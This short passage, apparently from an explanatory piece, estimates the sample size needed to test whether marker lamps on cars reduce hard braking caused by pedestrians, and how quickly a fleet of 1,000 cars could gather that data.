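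Such a test would need a lot of data. Suppose pedestrians force an unmarked car to brake hard in 2 of every 10,000 encounters, and marker lamps would reduce this by a fifth. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1.8 million encounters with the lamps on and as many with them off. No laboratory could recruit enough people for that, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each met 100 pedestrians a day could collect the data in about five weeks, or longer if encounters on the same street tended to turn out alike.
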